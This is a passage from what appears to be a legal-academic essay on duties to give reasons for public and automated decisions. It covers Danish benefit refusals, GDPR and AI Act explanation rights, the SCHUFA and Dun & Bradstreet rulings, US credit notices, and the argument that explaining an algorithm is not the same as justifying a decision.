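Ankestyrelsen divides adequate reasons into the assessment of the case, the facts that carried weight, and the legal requirements. The caseworker must also respond to the applicant's views and explain why any information that the applicant thinks important did not count. Suppose the child in the benefit example has migraines. An adequate (and invented) refusal might read:

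> We have decided under section 87 of the Child's Act not to cover your lost earnings. The law requires either a substantial and permanent loss of function or a serious chronic or long-term illness. We find that your daughter has no such loss of function. We accept that her migraine is chronic, but we do not consider it serious, because it does not have grave effects on her daily life now that she takes preventive medicine. We must normally assess how a child functions with her medicine. There is an exception if stopping it would put her life in immediate danger or soon cause a substantial and lasting loss of function, but her doctor expects neither. We have given weight to the hospital's statement of 12 May. The hospital expects the migraine to last for years, but reports that the attacks have fallen from two a week to about one a month since she started the medicine in January. She spent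 five nights in hospital before then and none since. Her school reports that she missed ten days in the past year, eight of them before January, and that she follows normal lessons without extra help. You told us that you cannot work full-time because you must be able to collect her from school. We have not given this decisive weight, because the school has called you only twice since January. You can appeal to Ankestyrelsen within four weeks of receiving this letter by sending your appeal to us. We will first reconsider the case ourselves.

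The parent may still disagree, perhaps because the attacks now come mostly at weekends, when the school would not notice them. But the parent now knows that this is the fact to prove, and Ankestyrelsen can check whether the municipality looked into it. Whether the reasons are adequate does not depend on whether the decision is correct.

An inadequate version would be much shorter:

> We have assessed your application under section 87 of the Child's Act. After an overall assessment of all the information in the case, we find that you do not meet the conditions for lost earnings.

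The section number is correct, but the parent cannot tell which condition the child did not meet or which facts mattered to the decision. The municipality could send the same two sentences to every family it refuses, so they do not commit it to any position in the next case.

Standard wording is acceptable when it fits the facts, but it cannot replace an assessment. In 1991 the EU's Court of Justice reviewed the European Commission's refusal to let a German university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had refused on the grounds that a European company made an equivalent instrument. The Court held the refusal invalid, partly because the Commission had repeated the wording of an earlier decision without giving scientific reasons for calling the two instruments equivalent.

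### Why courts distrust late reasons

Suppose the parent appeals with a diary of the weekend attacks, and the municipality now claims its real reason was that the child does not need care at home, even if the illness is serious. That might be a sound legal ground, but courts are wary of reasons that first appear after a challenge.

In *Ermakov*, an English case from 1995, Westminster council refused to house a family who had left Greece, telling them that it could not confirm their account of harassment by relatives. In court, a council officer gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the account was true. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason. Officials may clarify their reasons later, but they generally may not replace them.

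The person writing late reasons already knows the objections and wants to win, and by then the family has spent its time and money answering the original ground. Late reasons also can't have improved the decision, because nobody had to think them through before deciding. Sivilombudet therefore stresses the Norwegian rule that an authority must give its reasons at the same time as the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice takes much the same view.

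American courts add an argument about who has the power to decide. In *Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. The commission relied on principles from earlier court cases, but the Supreme Court thought those principles did not support the order. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the commission gave when it issued it. If judges upheld the order on other grounds, they would be making a choice that Congress had left to the commission.

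The commission then reached the same result for its own reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. One could see this as four wasted years. German law puts more weight on avoiding such repetition and lets an authority supply missing reasons until the end of the last court proceedings that examine the facts. This saves time and effort when the outcome is bound to be the same, but it weakens the incentive to get the reasons right at the start. The problem is smaller when an appeals body decides the whole case afresh, because it then gives its own reasons.

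Even reasons given on time may not describe how someone reached a decision. Schauer recounts the American legal realists' view that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. A ban on late reasons cannot prevent this, because it only sets the date by which the authority must commit to its reasons.

### Whether reasons make automated decisions seem fairer

People tend to rate automated public decisions as less fair than human ones. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether giving reasons narrows this gap. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2026, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam.

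The experiment had 4,250 participants, selected to match the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each read about three invented cases: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's degree. The researchers randomly varied who had decided, using either a human signature or a statement that the decision was fully automated. They also varied the reasons, which gave ten groups of 408 to 436 people.

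Some participants saw only the outcome. Others also saw a sentence stating that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, or a description of the general criteria. The last two versions, one causal and one counterfactual, added an individual assessment to the criteria. In the daycare case, the causal version stated that the centres the mother had chosen were full, and the counterfactual version stated that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

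| Reasons in the notice | Gain in fairness, human decision | Gain in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The gains are in points on the seven-point scale, compared with a notice that gave no reasons. Individual reasons raised scores for both human and automated decisions, but more for automated ones. The gap between the two was more than 0.47 points in each of the three versions without an individual assessment. It fell to 0.21 with the counterfactual and 0.17 with the cause.

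With individual reasons, the gap closed more in some cases than in others. It was less than 0.1 points for the university application. For the asylum seeker it was about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance in this study. A clear gap remained in the daycare case, at 0.26 points with the cause and 0.36 with the counterfactual.

These results are encouraging for authorities that give individual reasons, but they concern short, clear explanations of simple decisions about imaginary people. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether the effect would hold for contested decisions that involve discretion, such as whether a child's illness is serious.

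Perceived fairness is also a poor test of legal adequacy. The sentence about "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings, although it contained nothing people could use in an appeal. For university applications decided by a human, it raised them about as much as individual reasons did. An authority could therefore get part of the increase in perceived fairness from boilerplate alone.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem with human oversight, "human-washing", in which a nominal check makes a flawed process look legitimate. They ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely checked it. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed.

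## Rights to an explanation of an automated decision

The Danish municipality must give the refused parent its reasons whether or not software played any part in the refusal. Several laws add rights specific to automated scoring and decisions. A *right to an explanation* lets the affected person find out how such a decision was made. Depending on the law, the decision-maker may have to provide a trace of the calculation, a list of the factors that counted, an account of the process that an ordinary person can follow, or a legal justification for the decision.

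| Law | Decisions it covers | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | An intelligible account of the process |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | An intelligible account of the system's role, and the "main elements" of the decision |
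| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | An intelligible account of the credit check, and a human review |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without software | A list of factors |
| French administrative code | Individual decisions by public bodies that use an algorithm | Something close to a trace, in intelligible form |
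| Italian Council of State, 2019 | Decisions that public bodies make by algorithm | An account of the process that states the legal rule behind the formula |

### What the GDPR's wording left open

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the decision. A public authority would normally need authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data,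 which includes health data such as the number of nights a child spent in hospital.

Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and envisaged consequences. Neither article contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the regulation. This recital lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot create a duty by themselves.

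In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The European Parliament had wanted to put such a right in the article on automated decisions, but the final text left it out. The three also pointed out that the phrase "the logic involved" appears both in Article 15 and in Articles 13 and 14, which cover the notice that organisations give when they collect data. At that stage there is no decision to explain, so they reasoned that the phrase must mean a general description of how the system works, and that it should mean the same in Article 15.

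Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate an explanation of a system from an explanation of its decisions. With the benefit score, for example, a parent who knows the formula, the threshold and the child's three figures can work out the −0.8 and the refusal without further explanation.

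Wachter and colleagues were right that a recital is a weak basis for a right. Their argument about Article 15 was less convincing, because a person can make an access request after the decision, when there is a specific result to explain. But Selbst and Powles's point is much stronger for a three-line formula than for a neural network, where a general description of "the logic" would not let anyone derive the result. The dispute remained unresolved for almost eight years.

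### When one company scores and another decides

A second gap in Article 22 came from its reference to a "decision". A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its methods and said the rest was a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. If that were correct, she could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know SCHUFA's formula.

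The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that producing a score about a person is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the Court on a later case.

The Court did not say how heavily a decision must rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. Suppose the Danish municipality bought its scores from a company and caseworkers signed every letter. If the caseworkers refused nearly every claim that scored below 0.5, the score would probably count as the decision despite their signatures, assuming that courts apply the ruling to benefits as well as to contracts. If they read each file and often departed from the score, Article 22 would probably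 not apply, and the family would have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled most of the dispute over Article 15. The operator turned down a customer, called CK in the case, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked Austria's data protection authority for help, and it ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had infringed her right of access by neither giving her meaningful information nor adequately explaining why it could not.

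The judgment was final, but CK still did not get her explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, thought the agency had already told her enough. She challenged that in a Viennese court, which noticed a discrepancy. According to Richard de la Tour, the information the agency had sent CK showed a particularly high credit rating, but the agency had actually profiled her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The information therefore did not seem to describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

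The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included her personal data and any weights attached to them, the mathematical formula, an explanation of every value in the formula, and the functions that turned her data into those values. To let her check that the information was true, the agency would also have to list at least 25 comparable people it had scored at about the same time with the same rule, without anonymising them. The court recognised that this would infringe those people's privacy, and the agency said its algorithm was a trade secret. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure the GDPR requires.

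The Court held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result in their case. It reasoned that people cannot sensibly give their views on an automated decision or contest it without understanding it. That is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company's explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data was used, and how. The judgment also requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", in a passage quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen.

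The phrase "actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, and the answer that CK received would not meet that requirement. Some post hoc explanations may not meet it either. LIME's coefficients, for example, come from a substitute model, so a company that presented them as the principles it had applied would be overstating what it knew. The Court did not discuss such methods, and later courts will have to decide how close an approximation must be.

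Because an explanation must be concise and intelligible, the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to a summary of the ruling by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. Most people cannot read the formula, and the description would be too long to be useful. The Court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

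This means that CK's expert asked for the wrong kind of information, at least in requesting the formula. But the ruling does not forbid companies from disclosing formulas, and for a score as simple as the benefit score, the formula with a short commentary might be a good explanation.

The Court suggested counterfactuals as one way to comply. It might be appropriate, it said, to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed much the same with the computer scientist Chris Russell in 2017, as something companies could offer without opening the black box. An explanation for the Danish family along these lines might read:

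> Our software compared your claim with claims we decided in earlier years. It used three facts about your child from the past twelve months: 5 nights in hospital, 1 long-term prescription and 10 missed school days. A higher figure for any of these makes approval more likely. Your claim scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we refuse claims below 0.5. We would have approved it if your child had spent 15 nights in hospital and nothing else had changed.

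This explanation would probably satisfy the Court, and it is useful because a parent whose child really spent 15 nights in hospital will see at once that the register is wrong. But the letter does not mention whether the illness is serious, which is the question under section 87 of the Child's Act. The Court also did not say which of the many true counterfactuals a company must give, so the municipality could have mentioned prescriptions instead.

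The Court chose a compromise on trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's protected data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This procedure would have helped the teachers in Houston, whose employer could not see the code either. However, as the Viennese court had pointed out, the person may have to trust somebody else's check. The quality of that check also depends on the expertise available to the authority or judge.

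The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so the ruling did not itself give CK an explanation. Regulators elsewhere have since enforced the same duties. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit. The company had not given these customers enough information when they asked why.

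### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have listed the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

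The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, returned to the old wording. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that this preserves the Court's reading in the SCHUFA case, under which Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle. Barczentewicz favours a more permissive law and regrets that one of the Commission's clarifications, on the exception for contracts, survived only in a recital. It would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then refuse loans by software alone without first showing that its staff could not make the decisions.

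Access requests may become easier to refuse. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), describes some requests as abusive, for example when someone wants to provoke a refusal to claim compensation, or offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. It also mentions requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure or burden public authorities. A parent's request for an explanation to prepare an appeal should not count as abusive, since the Court of Justice has tied the right to that purpose. Still, an authority might try to use the wording to refuse a request it dislikes.

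The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). A joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Until the two institutions agree, the existing articles and the Court's interpretation of them apply.

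### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers many decisions that the GDPR leaves out, because it applies even when a human made the final decision. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as a public benefits system. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list, such as those for electricity supply. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

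That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that uses the system must supply them, even if another company built the system. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the person this right.

The part about the system's role calls for an intelligible account of the process. The municipality would have to tell the Danish family whether the score decided their claim or only determined which caseworker read it. The phrase "the main elements of the decision" is harder to classify because the Act does not define it. It could mean the most important factors in the calculation, or it could include the facts and legal grounds the municipality relied on. Górski goes further and proposes reading these rights as rights to a justification.

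The right in Article 86 has applied on paper since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. Article 86 has no start date of its own, so it follows the Act's general one. The amendments of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on which systems are high-risk and the duties that follow. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments do not mention it.

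In practice, the right applies to almost nothing. Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed and starts to apply on 2 December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date. If that date is 2 December 2027, every system in use today is exempt for now.

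A court would probably read the amendments as giving organisations more time, because that is what they were meant to do. A family's lawyer could argue that the date is ambiguous because other sections of Chapter III started sooner, and that Annex III lists benefits systems whatever the status of Article 6. Under the court's likely reading, systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so a family refused benefits by a tool that a municipality installed in 2026 and never redesigned might have no right under Article 86 until then.

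The invented benefit score might fall outside the AI Act altogether. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system suggest that well-established methods such as logistic regression can fall outside it. The guidelines are not binding, and they make some sense, since a formula with three weights is easy to explain without special legislation. But the family has the same interest in an explanation whether the municipality used a formula or a neural network.

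### Credit checks in the EU

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers a narrower subject but sets fewer conditions. Article 18(8) applies whenever a check on a borrower's ability to repay "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower does not have to show that software made the decision alone or that the lender drew strongly on a score.

The borrower can ask for human intervention. The lender must then give "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It must also let the borrower respond and, on request, review both the assessment and the credit decision. Like the GDPR, the directive requires an understandable explanation of the process. It goes further by linking that explanation to a review of the result, so a borrower who finds an error can report it.

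Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Borrowers' rights come from the national laws that implement the directive, so those rights may vary in detail and start late in countries that missed the deadline. CK would probably have gained nothing from the directive, because a phone service that a customer pays for month by month is not normally credit.

### American credit notices

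The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it added a duty to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal grounds for the refusal. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

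The applicant receives little more than a list of factors. The commentary states explicitly that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant can use the list to spot an incorrect record or guess what to improve, but cannot tell how much each factor mattered or why the lender considers it relevant to repayment.

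The commentary addresses how to pick the main factors, a question the EU rules leave open. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. It can also use other methods if they give substantially similar results.

The rule considerably narrows the lender's choice, but the letter can still depend on which of the two reference groups the lender uses. Changing the group can change which factor comes first, as it did with the benefit score's Shapley values.

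The bureau published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In 2022 it said that a model's complexity or opacity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender that cannot give them may not use the model for such decisions. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the sample form attached to Regulation B when the real reason is not listed. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of what the person bought and where, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

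The circulars were never binding law, and it is doubtful how much weight they still carry. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would rely less on guidance in general. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars. The Act and Regulation B make no exception for complicated models, and the commentary's requirement to describe the factors actually scored applies to a neural network as much as to a points table.

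### Public algorithms in France and Italy

French law is the most specific about what a public body must disclose. Under the administrative code, an individual decision based on an algorithm must include a notice saying so. On request, the authority must provide four things in intelligible form: how and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data it processed and their sources, its parameters and their weights as applied to the person's situation, and the operations it carried out. For the refused family, these disclosures would include most of the entries in a good trace, from the hospital register to the weight of 0.08.

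In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed authorities to make more decisions by algorithm alone, citing the law's safeguards. Under the law, an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose the algorithm's main characteristics without breaching a protected secret, or if the algorithm processes sensitive data. When someone appeals, the authority must reconsider the case without relying only on the algorithm.

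The Council also held that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. Authorities therefore may not base decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. A municipality that retrained its benefit model once a year and checked each version would pass this test. It would still have to involve a human in the decision, because the model uses hospital nights and prescriptions, which are health data.

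The French rules require more detail about the calculation than the Court of Justice does, and they also limit which systems an authority may use. A French authority cannot make a decision solely with a model that nobody at the authority can explain, however accurate it is.

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, came closest to asking for a justification. Its April 2019 ruling concerned teachers whom the education ministry had hired under a national recruitment plan. Software had assigned them to provinces without regard to their stated preferences, even though their preferred provinces had posts available, and nobody could tell them how it had made the assignments.

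The court did not object to automating a large, standardised procedure, and thought it could make the administration faster and more impartial. But it held that the algorithm must be fully "knowable". People must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. A technical formula must come with explanations of the legal rule behind it that citizens and judges can understand, so that a judge can review whether the rule is reasonable and lawful. The court ruled against the assignments because the teachers could not understand how the software had distributed the posts.

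A second ruling, in December 2019, was blunter about secrecy than the Court of Justice later was. It held that companies supplying software used to exercise public power accept the transparency this requires, so they cannot rely on confidentiality to withhold the algorithm from the people affected.

The demand for a legal rule is much easier to meet for software that people wrote to carry out a rule, such as a program for ranking teachers and filling posts, than for a trained model. A Danish municipality under the same duty would have to put the weight of 0.08 into words, perhaps as "each night in hospital is evidence that an illness is serious". The appeals board could then ask where this appears in section 87, and how the municipality would handle the case of a child who has daily seizures but is rarely admitted.

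## Why an account of the algorithm is not a statement of reasons

A municipality could publish its benefit model, give every refused family a perfect trace, and still leave out the legal reasons for its refusals. The argument for this claim runs as follows:

1. An account of an algorithm's internal working identifies what caused its output.
2. A duty to give reasons requires the authority to show that its decision follows from the facts under the law.
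3. No account of causes can show that by itself.
4. Therefore even perfect explainability does not discharge the duty.

Several authors have defended versions of this argument. In 2021 the legal scholars Henrik Palmer Olsen and Jacob Slosser and the computer scientist Thomas Hildebrandt distinguished causal from legal explanation, using the Danish benefit for lost earnings as their example. Waller, Waller and Yeung argue for a similar conclusion from three case studies. Górski uses the example of credit scoring and concludes that the law needs "justifiable AI" more than explainable AI.

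### Two children with the same figures

Two children might each have 5 nights in hospital, 1 long-term prescription and 10 missed days of school. One is the girl with migraine, whose attacks have fallen to about one a month and who follows normal lessons. The other is a boy with epilepsy who has seizures on most days and always needs an adult within reach, but he rarely needs hospital treatment and an assistant goes to school with him.

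Both children get a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31, and the municipality refuses both claims. The two traces are identical apart from names and dates, because the facts that distinguish the children never entered the model. The first refusal is probably lawful, but the second probably isn't, because the second child has seizures on most days, which have grave effects on daily life. An account that fits both a lawful refusal and an unlawful one cannot show that either is lawful.

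The refusal would follow if the municipality added the premise that a child who spends only five nights a year in hospital is not seriously ill. But the formula doesn't contain this premise, only a weight that reflects what caseworkers did in the past. To defend the premise as law, the municipality would have to argue from section 87 and the official definition of "serious", and the boy with epilepsy is a counterexample.

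Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation. Ten more hospital nights would have reversed the refusal, but no legal rule requires 15 nights, so Ankestyrelsen could not uphold the refusal on that ground. The boy's parents would learn which inputs change the software's output, but they need a record of his seizures to win their appeal.

Górski explains the gap with a distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how someone arrived at an idea, and the *context of justification* is how they defend it. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake biting its own tail had suggested the ring structure of benzene to him, but chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence. Górski argues that technical methods describe the context of discovery, whereas the affected person needs a justification, which consists of the facts of the case, the relevant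 legal or contractual provisions, and a chain of argument connecting them.

Courts face a similar problem with expert witnesses. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, according to Górski, but the law does not bind them to it, and they cannot justify a judgment merely by reporting that an expert has settled the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score. By this standard, a bank does not adequately explain why it refused a loan if it reports only that the model gave a score of 0.31.

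Górski also draws on earlier studies in which lawyers tried out technical explanations. Some were unsure how to interpret texts in which software had marked the passages that most influenced its classification. Tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. Better presentation might solve part of this problem, but showing the marked passages more clearly would still not make them a legal argument.

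### When an explanation names the right facts

One objection is that an account of causes can contain exactly the facts a lawyer wants. Suppose the municipality rebuilt its model around features closer to the legal criteria, such as how many months the illness will last and how many hours of supervision the child needs. An explanation might then read "refused mainly because the doctor expects the illness to last eight months". That looks much like the reason in the school-refusal case.

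Doshi-Velez and colleagues give this objection some legal support. They surveyed American law and found that when it requires an explanation from a person, the explanation must typically show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. If the law required nothing more, an accurate list of causes would be enough.

But a model can use a relevant fact in a way that the law does not. In the original benefit model, a prescription always raises the score, although medicine that works well can count against a claim. An explanation that named "one long-term prescription" as the main factor in an approval would identify a relevant fact, but under the law that fact might have weighed against the claim.

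Even so, the better model would give the municipality much of what it needs to state its reasons. A caseworker who knows that the forecast of eight months drove the result knows which fact to check, and may need only one or two more sentences to turn it into a legal reason. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) similarly treats explanation as part of justification, which must also show why the decision is right.

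### Babic and Cohen's parole clerk

The account of the algorithm has so far been assumed to be accurate. Babic and Cohen separately object to post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a black box by approximating it. They say these explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced after the fact. If so, the methods do not even give a reliable account of causes.

Their main analogy is a parole hearing. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he hadn't. But the successful prisoners might also all have volunteered for a city clean-up, and the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about either. The prisoner may spend a year studying for a diploma that has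 no effect on the judge's decision.

The clerk might also have found that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. A person would reject that pattern as absurd, because people know something about how judges think. An approximation method includes no such knowledge, so it would rate both patterns equally if they fitted the decisions equally well.

Babic and Cohen show the practical danger with their fictitious law school, which now uses a small neural network to admit students. A straight-line approximation of the network works well for applicants with average marks. But for someone with an entrance test score of 175, it puts the required undergraduate average at about 3.0, while the network requires at least 3.4. The school could draw a second line that fits this applicant better, but that line would misdescribe how the network treats others. Two rejected applicants who compared their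 letters might find that each would have been admitted under the rule in the other's letter.

This is a serious problem if the school presents either line as its admissions rule, but less so if it calls the line a rough guide to how the network treats similar applicants, since a curve has different slopes in different places. The charge of insincerity also does not apply to every post hoc method. For example, a counterfactual that the municipality finds by running its model is true of that model.

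Babic and Cohen exempt interpretable models from their criticism because people can read the actual calculation. They would not require such models everywhere, since that could reduce accuracy, but they tentatively favour banning opaque ones in some cases that involve democratic freedoms or procedural justice. Their objection does not apply to the benefit model, which is interpretable. But the two children with identical traces are still a problem, so replacing every opaque model with an interpretable one would meet Babic and Cohen's objection without fulfilling the duty to give reasons.

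### How much the law asks for

Some duties to give reasons require less than a legal justification. Canada's Bill C-27, which Babic and Cohen discuss, would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated decision that could significantly affect them. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but a similar American rule on credit refusals is in force. A faithful list of factors can satisfy such a duty, so the argument does not apply to it.

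The law does not always require an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that American courts cannot make jurors explain why they believed a witness. One justification is that public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. In product liability cases, the injured person can win without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose a poor design. A duty to give reasons is one legal tool among several. The argument here concerns only duties that require legal grounds, as the Danish and German ones do.

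Credit is an intermediate case. Górski wants courts to read the EU's rights to an explanation broadly enough to include a justification. One reason is that the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to express their views and seek a review, and they need arguments to do so. Górski also cites European data protection guidelines under which organisations should explain why they consider certain data pertinent. But a bank has much more freedom to refuse a customer than a municipality has to refuse a benefit. The directive does require the bank to use relevant and accurate financial information, so the bank can justify its choice of factors under that rule. Beyond that, there may be little law to apply, and a good account of the factors comes closer to a full justification than it would in welfare law.

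### Good reasons and actual reasons

According to Babic and Cohen, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield raises a different objection. She accepts that the law requires a justification but denies that it has to match how the decision was made. In her example, a bank's black-box software turns down a borrower. The bank may not know which figures were decisive, but it can truthfully say that her income was too low for the loan. On this view, that is enough, because income is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan. The borrower's race would not be, whether or not it influenced the software.

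Mathilde Cohen has made a related argument about judges. She distinguishes *motivating reasons*, which explain why someone acted, from *normative reasons*, which justify the act. She claims that the law often requires only normative reasons from decision-makers.

Babic and Cohen reply that people rely on stated reasons when they plan. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap between them was too wide, the follower will misjudge what the leader does in the next cloud, and they may crash, even though either reason would have justified slowing. They also imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse when sentencing Black defendants harshly but never mentions it when sentencing white ones. Each judgment looks justified on its own, and the discrimination appears only when the cases are compared.

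The reply is convincing for benefits decisions. If the municipality refused because of the boy's nights in hospital but wrote that his epilepsy would not last long enough, his parents would get a new medical forecast, apply again, and be refused again. English and American courts already hold authorities to the grounds on which they acted, which would make little sense if any good reason were enough.

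Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree with Hadfield on one important point. Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, the considerations the decision-maker actually relied on. Slosser and Olsen respond that it is concerned with the institution's justifying reasons, not a particular official's motives. For example, the parent has no use for knowing that a caseworker wanted to get through the files quickly. They conclude that a black box could meet the legal standard if it produced justifications as good as a human's.

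A municipality's decision letter should contain the municipality's reasons, not the caseworker's mood. But an institution can also act on one ground and announce another. The duty to give reasons is therefore better understood as requiring both that the stated grounds justify the decision and that the authority relied on them. An account of the software can help to check whether the authority relied on those grounds, but it cannot supply the justification.

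### What reasons do to the person who gives them

The familiar functions of giving reasons are to improve decisions, help people contest them and respect their agency. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add a fourth, which is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that most of these functions depend on how giving reasons affects an official, whereas a model calculates the same output whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation.

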